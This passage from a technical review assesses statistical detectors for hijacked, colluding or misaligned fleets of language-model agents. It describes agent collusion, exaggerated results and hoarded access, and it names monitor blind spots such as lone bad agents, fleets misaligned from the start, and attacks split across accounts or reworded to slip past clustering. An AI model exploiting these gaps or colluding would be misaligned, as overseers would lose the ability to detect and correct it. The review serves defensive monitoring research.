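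The shifts in the collusion experiments were much larger than 0.22. When Mohsin and Rahman let agents choose whether to collude, the scores of those that joined averaged 4.9 standard deviations above a normal message, and the scores of those that refused averaged 2.2. A fixed limit on each agent's score would catch most of the agents that joined from a single message, so there would be little reason to look at the fleet's covariance.

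Covariance becomes useful when a weak influence comes and goes in several agents at once. If the affected agents' scores rise by δ during the same fraction p of readings and are normal the rest of the time, the correlation between any two is

r = p(1 − p)δ² / [1 + p(1 − p)δ²]

For δ = 1, the correlation is 0.2 when the influence is present half the time, 0.08 when it is present a tenth of the time, and zero when it is always present. Such synchronised episodes seem plausible for hijacked agents that respond to a shared signal, but the experiments above don't test for them.

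### Copies of one model already agree

Models tend to make the same mistakes, so a fleet's baseline may already contain strong correlations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 349 models on one question set and 71 on another. On the first set, two models that were both wrong would agree 12.7% of the time if they chose at random among the wrong answers. Every pair agreed more often, and the errors of more accurate models were more alike. The closest case to a fleet of copies is a pair of Llama models, one built on the other. When both were wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time.

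*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar agreement. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of the questions, or about one in 63. If their errors were independent, all 15 would miss the same question only about once in 33,000 questions, even if each model were wrong half the time.

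Part of this agreement comes from the questions, since almost any model will tend to choose certain wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by comparing each pair's agreement with how often other models choose the same answer. In a fleet, shared mistakes produce correlation over time only if the agents receive similar inputs at the same time. Copies that would make the same mistakes on the same file may still have uncorrelated streams if they process unrelated files.

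When copies behave in a correlated way, a partial hijack can be easier to detect because the affected agents stop moving with the others. Suppose 20 agents each have a variance of 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.5. The variance is 10.5 along the direction that moves them all together and 0.5 along every other direction. Then suppose a hijack puts ten of them under a separate common influence, so that the correlation is still 0.5 within each half but zero between the halves. The variance of the contrast between the halves rises elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.5, although no agent's mean or variance has changed. A detector that has projected out the old common direction would easily detect this change.

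A healthy group of agents that moved to a different project would produce the same pattern, so the alarm would show only that the fleet had split.

### Failures that leave the covariance alone

A single bad agent in a fleet of independent agents creates no correlation, because the other agents don't move with it. Its own average or variance may change, and a separate chart for each agent can track both. Even among colluders, a lone agent was the hardest case for Mohsin and Rahman's methods. A single bad agent is easier to detect if the fleet normally moves together. In the example of 20 agents with a correlation of 0.5, suppose one starts to vary independently of the rest. The variance along the direction that separates it from the others rises from 0.5 to 1.45. Relative to the noise, this is a spike of strength 1.9, nearly twice that of the original 20-agent example.

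Many agents may also go wrong in different ways and at different times. For example, one may exaggerate its results, another may skip checks, and a third may hoard access rights. Covariance monitoring then detects nothing, but the average of a probe score could still rise, since Nadaf's models learned different kinds of bad advice but shifted in the same internal direction. The operator would then do better to monitor activations for a change in the mean than actions for a change in covariance.

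If a fleet is misaligned from its first day, there is no change-point. The operator records misaligned behaviour as the baseline, and CUSUM does not raise an alarm as long as the fleet keeps behaving that way. Detecting this requires a comparison with something outside the fleet, such as a trusted earlier model.

Mohsin and Rahman tested a version of this by training a collusive goal into a model's weights, so that no prompt mentioned it. In about 100 discussions per condition, their main probe separated these agents from honestly trained ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995). But at the alarm threshold set on the earlier experiments, it also flagged 21% of discussions with honestly trained agents and 28% of those with the original model. The probe for the agent's own choice raised no false alarms on either group but caught only 14% of the misaligned discussions. Setting a better threshold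 requires runs from a fleet known to be healthy, which an operator in this position doesn't have.

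## How well have detectors of this kind worked on language-model agents?

Nobody appears to have published a test of Subspace-CUSUM on a fleet of language-model agents. The closest trial is still the drone flights of Lee and colleagues. Xie, who helped develop Subspace-CUSUM, recommends change-point detection for deployed language models in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (2026). But the article reports no experiment, and it proposes tracking one score per interaction, such as a safety rating, instead of the way many agents vary together.

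The closest evidence comes from control charts that Helm and colleagues tried on simulated learning agents. The remaining evidence comes from less similar detectors, some of which use CUSUM to monitor a single agent or text and others of which monitor a whole group by other methods.

### CUSUMs on a single agent or text

The largest of these trials is Dubey's, with 2,823 agent runs. A small network learns from healthy runs to predict the numbers that describe an agent's next step. The monitor measures how far each step departs from the prediction and adds up these errors in separate CUSUMs for the step's text, the model's uncertainty and the action. It raises an alarm when any of the three totals reaches a shared threshold. Dubey set the threshold so that 5% of healthy validation runs would trigger an alarm. This is a false-alarm rate per run, and it doesn't translate directly into an average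 run length.

In example runs with four kinds of injected fault, the alarm came one step after the fault. Results were much worse on AFTraj-2K, an outside benchmark from which Dubey used 1,882 runs. The monitor ranked failed runs above healthy ones fairly well (AUROC 0.745), but at the threshold for 5% false alarms it caught only 4.8% of the failures, no more than random alarms would. It usually had little time to detect a failure, since 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the first error. Of the 53 failures with at least nine steps left, it caught 51%, compared with 17% for a detector without memory. A fleet has an advantage here because its pooled readings continue when individual agents stop.

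False alarms also exceeded the target. In one comparison, the monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of healthy runs. A simple program that recalculated each run's stated total from the tool results caught 60% of failures, or 96% when it also checked that the agent had made every required tool call. It flagged none of 63 healthy runs. A statistical monitor seems a poor substitute for checking the work directly when an operator can do so.

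Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, tested a detector that looks for a change within a single prompt. Attackers can append an optimised string of words, called a suffix, that leads a model to ignore its safety training. The detector monitors the model's entropy at each token, a measure of how uncertain the model is about what comes next, standardised against the entropies of the operator's fixed system prompt. On LLaMA-2 7B it had an AUROC of 0.88. About 80% of the prompts that triggered it were attacks, and in those the alarm always came inside the suffix.

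The detector's threshold was chosen to give the best F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The test set had equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, and the reported figures imply that the detector caught about 84% of the attacks and flagged about 22% of the harmless prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, it would raise around 260 false alarms for every attack it caught. The best F1 threshold changes with the mix of attacks and harmless prompts, whereas a threshold set by average run length depends only on normal traffic.

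The rule would also be hard to run continuously. It subtracts no drift from the standardised readings, so the running total doesn't tend to fall in normal traffic. As a result, the average run length before a false alarm grows only with the square of the threshold, instead of exponentially. That may be tolerable within a short prompt but not in a continuous stream. Alshaalan and Rodrigues don't claim that their detector has CUSUM's optimality.

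Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, set thresholds by average run length (ARL). The data stream holds 33 features of each token in a generated text, and the change-point is the first token of a hallucination, a passage the model has made up. The ARL was 100 tokens and a typical answer had about 120, so the threshold allowed roughly one false alarm per answer. Even so, a CUSUM on a trained network's score caught only 24% of the onsets. The average delay for those it caught was 11.5 tokens, compared with a theoretical minimum of about 1.3.

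Itkin attributes most of the excess delay to the score, which captured 0.78 of the 3.5 units of divergence in the features. Improving the score would therefore help more than improving the model of accumulation.

### Two hints about covariance

Itkin's data offer some evidence that covariance is worth monitoring. The shift in the features' averages accounted for only 0.40 of the 3.5 units, so the hallucinated text differed more in the spread of its features than in their averages. At the same ARL, a CUSUM on the covariance term of the log-likelihood ratio detected 6.5 percentage points more onsets than the best token-by-token score. The gain appeared only on text from open-weight models. This detector was also a form of the exact CUSUM, and one that had to estimate the new directions would lose some of the gain.

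*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) applies the spiked covariance model to the activations of a single model. It computes the leading eigenvalues and related quantities over a sliding window of tokens, then passes them to a classifier trained on labelled examples. The best classifiers separated hallucinated from factual answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.94. It isn't clear that Subspace-CUSUM would respond to the same change, because although the leading eigenvalues had a larger sum in hallucinated answers, the spectrum as a whole was flatter and closer to pure noise. The hallucinated examples also came from pairing questions with unrelated passages, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise the mismatch.

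### A rule that failed on new models

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested CUSUM on conversations of 100 turns. In each turn, the user reports changes to a record such as a warehouse inventory and asks a question with an exact answer. When the model had to work from the full transcript, its accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within about 20 turns, even when the questions did not get harder. This left no normal period to use as a baseline, so Şenol tested the detectors on conversations in which a program supplied the correct record at every turn and accuracy fell only when the questions became harder at scheduled points.

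Şenol's rule monitored which answers were right, something an operator can rarely observe. Şenol developed it on GPT-4o-mini, aiming for alarms in at most 5% of conversations with no scheduled change, and then applied it unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. It detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations within 33 turns on one model and 1 of 18 on the other.

The rule itself caused part of the failure. It averaged the last 20 answers and ignored the first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first change came at turn 34 in two of the three drift schedules. The averages also mixed answers from before and after the change. But a single conversation also contained too little evidence. In simulations, the detectors caught 80% of changes within 33 turns only when accuracy fell by about 0.5, while the scheduled changes lowered it by 0.1 to 0.3.

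A later audit used individual answers instead of averages and measured them against turns 1 to 30. The new rule was more sensitive, catching 14 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama and 15 of 18 with Gemma. But the threshold, which Şenol had set on GPT-4o-mini, still didn't hold for Llama. The rule raised false alarms in 3 of 12 unchanged Llama conversations, compared with none of 12 for GPT-4o-mini. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, three or more alarms in 12 conversations would happen only about once in 50 tries.

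Signals that can be computed without knowing the correct answers did worse. A measure of logical coherence caught 5 and 8 of the 18 drifting conversations, usually later than the accuracy stream. When GPT-4o-mini worked from the full transcript, repeated samples of its replies became more alike as accuracy collapsed, so a monitor that treats agreement as a sign of health would have scored them as healthier.

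Şenol also worked out how much pooling helps. Suppose a monitor averages the correctness of answers over m conversations and the last W turns. The smallest fall in accuracy δ that it can reliably detect is about

δ = (z₁σ₀ + z₂σ₁)/√(mW)

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer before and after the fall, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the chosen false-alarm and detection rates. With a normal accuracy of 0.8, 20 turns, 5% false alarms and 80% detection, δ is 0.24 for one conversation, 0.10 for six and 0.05 for 18. The simulated detectors, which had to watch many turns, needed about 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1.

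On the real data, pooling six conversations let a CUSUM detect all three drift schedules in both new models. Each model had only two unchanged groups, and one of those four groups raised a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate remains unknown. The detections are good support for monitoring a fleet as a whole instead of each member separately. However, Şenol pooled an average, and the experiment did not test whether covariance would have improved detection.

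### Monitors that watch a group

*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) describes the published method most similar to a covariance monitor for interacting agents. After each turn, it estimates how much each agent's activity helps to predict every other agent's behaviour, beyond what the other agent's own history predicts. The estimates cover messages, shared memory, tools and execution, and form an influence matrix with one row and one column per agent. The monitor then computes the matrix's two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, which serve as the counterpart of eigenvalues for a matrix that need not be symmetric.

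The detector enters a watch state when λ₁ grows, the sum λ₁ + λ₂ grows and the ratio λ₂/λ₁ rises. An alarm then requires further signs, such as a strong path of influence through the group or persistence over several turns. The rule is not designed around an average run length. One of the further signs, that the relative change in λ₂/λ₁ exceeds the absolute change, seems to add nothing, because this is true of any rise in a positive number below one.

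Venkatesh and colleagues ran 727 scenarios in each of four agent frameworks, mostly with GPT-5.4. The attacks ranged from injected instructions to coordinated manipulation. These are their results for the AutoGen framework, with the false-positive rate held at 5%:

| Monitor | Attacks caught | Caught within five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reading one turn | 41% | 22% |
| Language model reading the last ten turns | 61% | 44% |
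| Language model reading the whole record afterwards | 71% | not applicable |
| BlindGuard, which looks for unusual agents in the message network | 65% | 52% |
| CASPIAN | 87% | 79% |

The result is encouraging for group-level statistics. The numbers for a second framework, LLM Debate, are harder to trust. CASPIAN catches 84% of attacks there in the comparison with other monitors, but no more than 76% of any one type in the breakdown by attack type.

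An influence matrix also differs from covariance in that it measures how one agent's behaviour spreads to another. If a planted email reaches 50 agents that never communicate, their activity may become correlated without any influence between them, and only the covariance would show it.

Two other group monitors did much better when the agents were alike. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) reports a monitor for secret coordination among language-model bidders in a simulated auction. The monitor's AUROC was 0.993 when the bidders were alike and 0.854 when they differed, and it stayed at 0.917 or above in markets of up to 100 similar bidders. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) reports a monitor that compares the internal representations of copies of one model and looks for concepts that only two copies share. In scenarios where honest agents had different roles, this monitor's AUROC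 fell to 0.519, close to chance, while a trained probe reached 0.729. A covariance baseline could in principle account for differences in behavior between coders and reviewers if the agents kept their roles long enough.

### Clustering suspicious requests across accounts

An attacker can also divide a task so that no single agent appears to do anything wrong. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built such an attack for hacking exercises. One model plans the work and gives agents in separate accounts small jobs that resemble ordinary engineering. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught only about 20% of these attacks at modest false-positive rates, but it caught essentially all attacks split into steps within a single conversation.

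Their own monitor works in four steps:

1. A small language model gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the request and its context into a vector, and the monitor assigns it to the nearest cluster of similar requests from all accounts.
3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries. The monitor adds up the highest scores and compares the sum with a threshold tuned on separate data.
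4. If the sum is high enough, or the new request is suspicious by itself, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse.

Brown and colleagues hid the attacks in harmless traffic from coding and web agents:

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
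| 10 | Clustering | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Clustering | 66% | 1.5% |

The clustering monitor could also catch 85% of attacks in the heavier traffic, but at that detection rate it refused 4.3% of harmless conversations, compared with 9.0% for the ordinary monitor. Clustering also caught attacks about 30% earlier. In the slowest 1% of cases, the attacker completed about 25 harmful steps before detection, compared with 37 under the ordinary monitor. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large.

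Clustering and covariance tracking both combine signals that are too weak to act on separately. Clustering groups requests with similar content, even when they come hours apart from accounts that exist for only one task, which would leave no correlation for Subspace-CUSUM to detect. Covariance tracking picks up activity that rises and falls at the same time, whatever its content. It could therefore detect agents that respond to a shared signal by doing completely different things, which clustering might place in separate clusters. In a two-month exercise, attackers with full access to the clustering monitor found that they could split an attack across clusters by renaming files or changing the vocabulary.

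In the same exercise, ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms. CUSUM addresses this problem because ordinary readings gradually bring its total back to zero. Running a separate CUSUM in each cluster seems worth trying.

### Compared with reading every transcript

Most alternatives to statistical monitoring use a language model to read what each agent has written and done. Some also use it to read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning the agent writes before it acts. The chain of thought can reveal the agent's intention directly, if the operator has access to it and the agent writes its real reasons there.

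Having a language model read every agent's steps takes a lot of computation. In Alshaalan and Rodrigues's tests, LLaMA Guard, a language model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, took about half a second per prompt on an H100-class chip. At that speed, checking one step a minute from each of 1,200 agents would occupy about 11 chips, and a judge model that reads long histories would need more. By comparison, updating the covariance matrix of 20 pooled features once a minute takes almost no computation.

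The two kinds of monitor also miss different things. In Dubey's test on 161 prompts, a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge caught 55% of the failures and flagged 5% of the healthy cases. It caught every agent that had drifted from its goal but only 18% of those that had received corrupted content, all of which the statistical monitor caught. A judge can also catch a lone bad agent, which a covariance monitor would usually miss, but the judge may overlook a pattern that exists only across the fleet.

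A monitor that reads the agents' text can explain an alarm by pointing to a sentence or a tool call. A Subspace-CUSUM alarm gives a rough starting time and a list of weights, which show which agents or features moved together but not why. Group monitors fall somewhere in between. In one AutoGen test, CASPIAN correctly identified the agent where the trouble started in 86% of cases, but its accuracy in finding the agent that passed the influence on was only 65% to 73% across settings.

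### Anomaly detection on the market

Companies already sell or preview anomaly detection for agents, usually by combining the two approaches. PYMNTS's *Google Brings All Enterprise AI Agent Tools Under One Roof* describes Google's Agent Anomaly Detection as statistical models alongside a language-model judge. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the service was in private preview in September 2026. A first layer that uses little compute scans all traffic for statistical outliers, and a language model examines the sessions that layer flags. Customers receive a severity level, a plain-language explanation and recommended actions.

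Pogorelec gives the example of an inventory agent whose user asks for 100 items at a time until the agent has retrieved the whole catalogue. The agent produces no errors and breaks no explicit rule. Statistical monitoring can flag the unusual volume, but a human or automated reviewer has to read the session to judge whether the user is doing a stocktake or stealing the data.

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a third layer that examines individual tool calls. The analysis runs separately from the agents' work, so it doesn't slow them down, but an agent may finish a harmful action before the verdict arrives. The documentation lists cascading failures among the threats covered, but it describes verdicts on flagged sessions and doesn't mention tracking covariance across a fleet.

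It also gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or delay. Google plans to let customers write their own detectors and check them against past traffic, so each customer should at least be able to measure false alarms. Exabeam (2026), a security company, has announced a competing product that covers multi-agent workflows. Both products show that there is demand for such monitoring, but there seems to be no public independent test of whether either one works.

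### An alarm that tells the operator where to read

Given a covariance alarm's drawbacks and how little it explains, its most sensible use is to prompt a closer reading of the agents' transcripts. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,200 agents are hijacked, with a pairwise correlation of 0.05 within the hijacked group. By a rough calculation, if an alarm prompted a judge as accurate as Dubey's to read every agent's transcript, the judge would flag about 27 hijacked agents and 60 healthy ones.

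The top eigenvector can help choose which agents' transcripts the judge reads. After 400 readings, the 100 agents with the largest weights should include about 37 of the 50 hijacked agents. If the judge read only those 100 agents' transcripts, it would read a twelfth as many and flag about 20 hijacked agents and three healthy ones. This requires a stream with a number for each agent, and a real hijack may be easier or harder to recognise than the failures in Dubey's test.

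There is some evidence that low-compute triggers reduce the work left for a second-stage check. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used their detector to decide which of 17,297 prompts LLaMA Guard should see. It cut the number of calls by 42% for the first version of LLaMA Guard and 34% for the second, with no loss in F1. These reductions are modest given that 96% of the prompts were harmless. Detection also depends on the accuracy of the second stage. Dubey modelled a monitor that passed cases to a judge, and replacing the judge's assumed accuracy of 90% with the measured 55% lowered the share of detection recovered from 82% to 43%.

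An operator should therefore not wait for a covariance alarm before reading agents' transcripts, because that would leave unread every case that doesn't change the covariance, including a lone bad agent and a fleet that was misaligned from the start. It would be safer to read a random sample of transcripts all the time and, after an alarm, to read more from the agents that moved together. Finding nothing wrong in those transcripts shouldn't automatically cancel the alarm, because each one may look harmless by itself.

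It is still unclear whether covariance is worth using even to show reviewers where to look. Simple counts of tool calls or failed logins could also do this, and nobody has published a comparison of the two methods on language-model agents in which reviewers read the same amount.

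## How often would it raise a false alarm when the agents' ordinary work changes?

Having reviewers read transcripts after every alarm is practical only if false alarms are rare. In theory, an operator can make them very rare with only slightly slower detection, but only if the fleet's normal behaviour never changes.

### From run length to the calendar

At one reading a minute, an ARL of 5,000 means about 105 false alarms a year. An operator who will accept only one a year needs an ARL of about 526,000, the number of minutes in a year. The first-order delay is proportional to the log of the ARL, which rises from 8.5 to 13.2, so the delay grows by only about 55%. For the exact CUSUM in the running example of 20 agents, it goes from 56 minutes to 86. For Subspace-CUSUM with a fixed window, the 55% applies to the time the statistic takes to reach the threshold, but not to the wait for the window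 to fill.

This trade-off is worthwhile because real attacks are probably rare. If a fleet suffers one detectable hijack a year, fewer than 1% of alarms are real at an ARL of 5,000, compared with about half at an ARL of 526,000. An operator with 50 fleets who wants one false alarm a year in total needs an ARL of 26 million for each fleet, which makes the delay twice as long as at an ARL of 5,000.

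The ARL is an average, and individual waits for a false alarm vary widely. In an unchanged stream, they roughly follow an exponential distribution, so even at an ARL of 5,000 there is a 25% chance of a false alarm on the first day. Lee and colleagues found 429 early alarms in 5,000 simulated runs. That is almost exactly the number expected from this distribution over 500 readings if no alarm is possible in the first 50.

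False alarms can also come in clusters. *Changepoint detection for dependent Gaussian sequences* (2013) points out that an ARL target doesn't limit how much the number of false alarms varies, and gives the example of a hospital where too many patient monitors sound at once for the staff to respond. Fifty fleets built on the same model face a similar risk, because one outage can disturb all of them at once.

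### When the noise level rises

Lee and colleagues assume that the operator knows the noise variance σ², and note that in practice it is usually estimated from calibration data. A day of independent readings from 20 independent agents is enough to estimate σ² to within about 1%, but σ² may change, for instance when the agents get busier and their activity becomes more uneven.

With one direction and a weakest spike of strength 0.5, the drift Δ is 1.25σ², so the total normally falls by an average of 0.25σ² per reading. If a harmless event raises the variance of every agent's score by 25%, the average addition rises to 1.25σ², which equals Δ, and the total no longer tends to fall. Any larger lasting rise makes the total climb on average until it eventually triggers a false alarm.

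The table gives approximate times to a false alarm for a detector calibrated to an ARL of 5,000, assuming independent, normally distributed readings. These times exclude the wait for the window to fill.

| Harmless rise in variance | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5 days |
| 10% | 19 hours |
| 25% | 5 hours |
| 50% | 1.5 hours |

Raising the threshold helps little, because without a downward drift the time to a false alarm grows only as the square of the threshold. After a 25% rise, the operator would need a threshold more than 40 times as high to limit false alarms to one a year. Increasing Δ works better but makes the detector less sensitive. With Δ at 1.5σ², the detector tolerates a rise of almost 50%, but a spike of strength 0.5 or less no longer makes the total climb.

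The operator can also divide each reading by a current estimate of the noise level, taken from the directions outside the principal subspace. This helps if all the agents become more variable by the same factor, but if only the coding agents do, their directions will still stand out. Using a current estimate also makes the baseline partly adaptive.

### When extreme readings are common

The logarithmic relation between the ARL and the delay also depends on extreme scores being very rare. With normally distributed data, a false alarm usually takes a run of fairly high scores, and each extra unit of threshold multiplies the ARL by about the same factor. If the scores instead have a heavy tail, so that the chance of a score above x falls only as 1/x³, a single extreme score can push the total over the threshold. The ARL then grows as the cube of the threshold, so the threshold has to grow as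 the cube root of the ARL rather than as its logarithm.

Reducing false alarms from one every three and a half days to one a year multiplies the ARL by 105, which multiplies the threshold and the climb by 4.7. A 90-minute climb becomes seven hours, while the normal model predicts two hours and 20 minutes.

Subspace-CUSUM is particularly vulnerable to heavy tails because it squares its measurements. If the chance of a measurement above x falls as 1/x⁶, a tail light enough for the fourth moment to be finite, the squared score has the same 1/x³ tail as the example. Counts of tool calls could easily have heavier tails.

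Qiu and Li, in *Distribution-Free Monitoring of Univariate Processes*, measured the effect of non-normal data on an ordinary CUSUM for the mean. They set its threshold to give an ARL of 500 on normal data and ran it on averages of five observations. The actual ARL fell to 396 with a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with four degrees of freedom) and to 349 with a strongly skewed one (chi-square with one). These drops are moderate, but averaging five observations reduces the extremes, and the largest extremes rarely occur within a run as short as 500.

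When Qiu and Li instead chose a transformation using 500 normal observations, the ARLs returned to 500 and 509. Another transformation gave worse ARLs than using none. A version based on ranks also kept its ARL but was efficient only for small shifts.

The simplest protection for a fleet is to cap each score. No single reading can then cause an alarm, and the ARL again grows exponentially with the threshold, but the detector reacts more slowly to a sudden, very strong change.

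### When successive readings resemble each other

An agent halfway through a long task will probably be just as busy in the next minute. Suppose successive readings have a correlation φ, which shrinks by the same factor with each further minute. An average of n readings is then only as precise as an average of this many independent ones:

n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

At φ = 0.5, three readings carry as much information as one independent reading. The squared scores lose less information because their correlation is lower, at φ², but false alarms still become much more frequent because chance runs of high scores last longer and push the total higher. For a detector with an ARL of 5,000 under independence, a rough calculation gives an ARL of 800 at φ = 0.5 and 110, or about two hours, at φ = 0.8.

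Those figures are for a detector that monitors a known direction. Subspace-CUSUM should do worse, because it estimates its direction from the readings just after the one it scores. If those readings resemble the scored one, the estimated direction is biased towards it and the score is too high, even in a normal fleet. Leaving a gap between the scored reading and the readings used for the estimate would reduce the problem, but would delay every detection by the length of the gap.

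*Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) shows the same effect in simulations of a CUSUM test. Serial correlation substantially increased false positives when the threshold was set for independent data, and raising the threshold by the correct amount controlled them. In *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024), the unadjusted detector always raised an alarm in some settings, which made it useless there. Raising the threshold generally worked better in that study than estimating the extra variance from the data.

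When the correlation is strong, the same paper recommends fitting a time-series model and monitoring its residuals, the part of each reading that the earlier ones don't predict. But *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods for Autocorrelated Data* warns that errors in the time-series model often strongly affect such charts. *Monitoring autocorrelated processes using a distribution-free tabular CUSUM chart* (Lee, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2009) offers an alternative chart for detecting shifts in the mean. This chart uses training data to estimate the sum of the covariances at all time lags, which measures how much the dependence inflates the variance of a long average. The operator doesn't have to specify the form of the dependence, but the dependence has to stay the same after training.

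### Harmless events that look like a hijack

In the cases so far, the fleet's ordinary work has changed only in how variable it is, or not at all. Many harmless events also change which agents or features move together. A news story that makes 20 customer-service agents busy at the same moments can produce exactly the same spike as a planted instruction.

| Event | Possible effect on the stream | Record that may explain it |
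|---|---|---|
| Model update | Every copy changes its habits on the same day | Version number, if the provider reports it |
| New system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | All agents start checking a queue on the hour | Log of prompt changes |
| New batch of agents | Agents on the same project rise and fall together | Start times and project assignments |
| Shared news event | Customers' questions arrive in waves | Volume and topics of incoming requests |

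Suppose an operator updates the model once a month and the system prompt once a week, which makes 64 changes a year. If half of them created a lasting spike of strength 1, Subspace-CUSUM would raise 32 alarms, most of them within hours of the change. Raising the ARL to a year would only delay these alarms. In the theory, they aren't false alarms, because the distribution did change. Alarms from harmless changes would far outnumber the false alarms that the ARL describes.

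Xie lists similar causes of change in deployed language models, including shifts in prompts and users, new retrieval sources and model updates. Xie recommends suspending the old statistical guarantees after such a break and rebuilding them under the new conditions. Rebuilding takes time, since by the earlier estimate a stream with one number for each of 1,200 agents needs more than eight days of baseline readings to remove its ordinary spikes well. Monthly model updates would then leave the fleet without a good baseline for about 100 days a year, and if every weekly prompt change altered the correlations, the operator would never finish a baseline. With 20 pooled features, the same formula gives only 200 readings, which take a little over three hours to collect.

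#### What the logs can explain

CUSUM estimates roughly when the change began, and the operator can compare that time with the logs to look for a likely cause. A match in time doesn't prove that the logged event caused the change, or that the event was harmless. For example, a model update may itself introduce misalignment.

Dismissing every alarm that dates to within two hours of a logged change would also let an attacker who knows the release schedule avoid review by starting just after a release. The dismissal windows would cover about 3% of the time with 64 changes a year, and 17% with a change every day. It would be safer to use the logs to decide what reviewers read first.

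The operator can also use the logs before any alarm, to subtract the current project average from each agent's score. This removes the effect of a surge in requests that shifts all the project's scores equally but, as with projection, it also hides a hijack that does the same.

### Setting the threshold by replaying real traffic

An operator can run the detector on recorded traffic and adjust the threshold until false alarms come at the intended rate, instead of relying on a normal model. *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data* (2020) does this by drawing readings at random, with replacement, from a record of normal behaviour. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (2021) simulates unchanged streams from reference data and adjusts the threshold over time so that, as long as no alarm has sounded, the chance of a false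 one is the same at every step.

Both methods reproduce the heavy tails in the record. But drawing individual readings in random order destroys any serial correlation, so a fleet operator should replay whole hours or days instead. Replay also can't produce a rare event that the record doesn't contain.

An operator who wants no more than one false alarm a year needs three years of replayed data without an alarm to be 95% confident that the ARL is at least one year, assuming the waits between false alarms are roughly exponential. Fifty similar fleets could supply this data in about 22 days if they were independent, but a shared model or outage makes them less so. The estimated false-alarm rate holds only if future normal work resembles the replayed data and that data contains no hijack.

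### E-detectors

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, offer a guarantee that doesn't require normal or independent data. The operator describes a whole class of normal behaviour, such as "the average score is at most this high", instead of a single distribution. An e-detector is a running quantity M, never negative, that satisfies

average of M at the alarm ≤ average number of readings before the alarm

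for every distribution in that class and every rule for stopping. If the alarm sounds when M reaches γ, the left side is at least γ. The right side is the ARL, so it must be at least γ too.

One can build such a quantity by betting with imaginary money. Let y be the component of a reading along some direction, scaled so that y² normally averages 1, and let μ₀ be the highest average that still counts as normal. At every reading the operator places one new unit on the claim that the fleet has just changed. Each reading then multiplies all the stakes by

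1 + λ(y² − μ₀)

where λ, the size of the bet, lies between 0 and 1/μ₀. If the expected value of y² never exceeds μ₀ in normal work, no stake grows on average. The total wealth then can't on average exceed the money paid in, which is one unit per reading. The argument doesn't use the shape of the distribution, so heavy tails do no harm.

In the running example, with the direction known and the best choice of λ, a first-order calculation gives the following delays for an ARL of at least 5,000:

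| Detector | Highest normal average of y² | Delay (readings) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact CUSUM | 1 (normal data only) | 56 |
| E-detector | 1 | 66 |
| E-detector | 1.25 | 144 |

Dropping the assumption of a normal distribution carries only a small penalty here. Allowing for a 25% rise in variance carries a much larger one, but the guarantee then holds under the rise that made the earlier detector raise a false alarm every five hours.

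Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on eight seasons of Cleveland Cavaliers basketball games. They assumed that the team's point difference never exceeded 80 and that its normal average was −1 or worse. With an ARL of at least 1,000 games, the detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

#### What the guarantee still requires

The expected value of the next y², given everything that has already happened, must stay below μ₀, even after a busy minute. In the running example with φ = 0.5, it exceeds 1.25 whenever the last y was more than about 1.41 from zero, which happens in 16% of minutes. The method allows dependent data, but the operator must either raise μ₀ or model the dependence.

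The operator also has to place each bet before seeing the reading. An e-detector for an unknown spike would have to estimate the spike's direction from earlier readings, so just after a change it would bet on nearly random directions.

If the operator has several candidate directions or spike strengths, the average of their e-detectors is also an e-detector with the same false-alarm guarantee. According to the review *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the number of e-detectors needed depends on the threshold and on how much normal and changed behaviour differ. Shin and colleagues bound the detection delay only for distributions with exponentially decaying tails. With heavier tails, the false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the operator doesn't know how long detection will take.

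### Monitoring by betting

An operator who can't say in advance what might change can let the detector learn it. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, do this for text and images. At each step their method works as follows:

1. It uses past observations to guess when a change may have happened.
2. It trains a classifier to tell the observations after that point from those before it.
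3. It scores the next observation with the classifier and subtracts the average score of a calibration set, a fixed sample of normal observations.
4. It multiplies the accumulated wealth by one plus a fraction of this difference, and raises an alarm at a threshold.

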